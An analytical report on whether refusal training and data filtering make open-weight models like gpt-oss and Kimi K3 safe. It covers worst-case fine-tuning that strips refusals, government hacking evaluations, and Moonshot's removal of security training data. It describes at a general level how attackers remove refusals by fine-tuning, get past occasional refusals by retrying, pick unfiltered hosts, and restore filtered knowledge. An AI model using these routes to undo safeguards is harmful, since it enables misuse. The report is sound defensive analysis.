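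Better refusal training doesn't help against an altered copy if fine-tuning can still remove the refusals. It can even widen the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measure. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance) from 7% to 63%, a gap of 56 points. If better refusal training cut the first figure to 0.7%, the second would still be 63%, and the gap would grow to 62.3 points. A developer deciding on a release should therefore look at the capability that remains after the attack rather than the size of the gap.

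### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. After training away gpt-oss-120b's refusals, they trained it further in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 security puzzles from competitions.

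OpenAI wanted to know whether such a model could reach "High" capability under the company's rules. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

One biology result shows why refusals can mislead. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below o3, a hosted model OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on all but one of the company's own biology tests.

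Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and extra training raised its scores only slightly. No version got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that solving three quarters of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 tries at each. An attacker searching for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

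OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

The tests may still have missed the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they didn't give the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Attackers can also use methods invented after the release. The researchers also warn that if every developer checks only that its model is little more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

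### Why a removable refusal may still help

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and say that developers can only hope to make it laborious enough to deter attackers. Whether that is worth doing depends on which attackers give up and what harm the rest can do.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for harmful help, and 950 of them give up after a refusal. For harassment or simple fraud, where the harm adds up over many users, stopping 95% of them is a large benefit. For a biological weapon, the 50 who carry on may include everyone who could have used the help, and one success could be catastrophic. It's hard to find a real figure for how many people give up after a refusal.

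Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model, and their customers usually can't edit it. Not every host adds a filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 through Moonshot's service with Moonshot's filter active, and through another company's service with no such filter. Customers of the second service depend much more on the refusals in the weights. Refusal training probably does the most good on unfiltered services like this one, although an attacker can look for the most permissive host.

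Safeguards can make attacks harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. The strongest safeguards often include filters outside the model, so these findings are better evidence about hosted services than about refusals in public weights.

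### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Refusal training can deter misuse only if the model refuses in the first place. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability published in July, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

The agencies used two main tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
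|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack.

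The assessment was mainly a test of ability. It gives no refusal rate and covers only hacking, so it is weak evidence of how K3 handles requests about weapons, for example. But on these tasks an attacker would have had little reason to remove K3's refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports similar experiences with earlier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times. The case for refusals as a deterrent to hacking is therefore weak at present, partly because developers have done so little refusal training.

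### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains less by removing the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data that excluded text related to biological threats.

Their filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two. This step clears about 92% of the text with very little computation. A small classifier can then check the rest, and the whole process takes less than 1% of the computation used in training. For the main pretraining text, the researchers were stricter and dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the total, which must have included a lot of harmless biology.

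The filtered models did no better than guessing in the harder of two question formats, and their general knowledge didn't measurably suffer. They resisted fine-tuning on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

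The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data would be harder. The relatively harmless documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Their view seems plausible, but they didn't test how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person with a search tool could find the same text without the model. This is less reassuring if the model can combine many documents that the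 person wouldn't understand.

A model trained on filtered data still needs refusal training, because filtering doesn't seem to teach it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because only precise knowledge depends on a small share of documents. Writing a threatening message, for example, doesn't require rare facts.

OpenAI had much less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving a dataset may leave most facts in place, since many documents repeat them. The two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison was much better controlled, but their models were small and not very capable, and a larger model might learn more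 from whatever the filter misses.

### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Moonshot therefore didn't start from scratch, so its filtering couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

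Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The removal lowered the score from 90.5% to 81.0%, a loss of only about a sixth of the improvement over K3's 33.3%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, five attempts instead of three would make up the difference. Real tasks vary, so it would probably take more.

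Moonshot's stated aim, according to AsiaOne, was to avoid releasing open weights that push the limits of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless. The company argued that open-weight models also help defenders inspect neglected software. DeepSeek's existing open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot figures reported by Constantin. The removal therefore lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above V4.1-Flash's to below it.

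K3.1 Pro is still very capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model released in June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. No open-weight model had reached this level before. The result fits Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro trails closed models by at least three months, but that lag does little to limit the danger, because a developer can stay a few months behind the frontier and still publish a more dangerous model each time.

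Maier reports no test of whether fine-tuning on hacking material would restore the lost ability, or whether the model could recover it from documents in the prompt. Those two tests revealed the most about filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Training a model with about 3 trillion weights would be expensive, which is some protection, but a well-funded attacker could afford it.

### What to test before release

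A developer should test the most dangerous version of its model that someone could plausibly make. That means removing the refusals, training the model further in each dangerous field, giving it search and software tools, and then measuring what it can do. If the developer has filtered the training data, it should also fine-tune the model on the missing material and see how quickly the ability returns. It should set an absolute limit on dangerous capability in advance, with a margin for better attacks in future. Comparisons with other open-weight models are useful but shouldn't be enough to approve a release.

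The developer should also test the refusals, because many people will use the model unchanged. These tests should run without any filter that a host could omit, and they should allow several attempts at each request. They should include the hacking and other technical tasks that current models often accept without a jailbreak. Good results would be a reason to expect less casual misuse, but they shouldn't make up for a bad result in the worst-case tests.

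Outside testers need access before the weights are public. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service from July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American assessment came out on July 23, which left the company up to four days to act on it. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on December 8, about a month after the weights became available to download.
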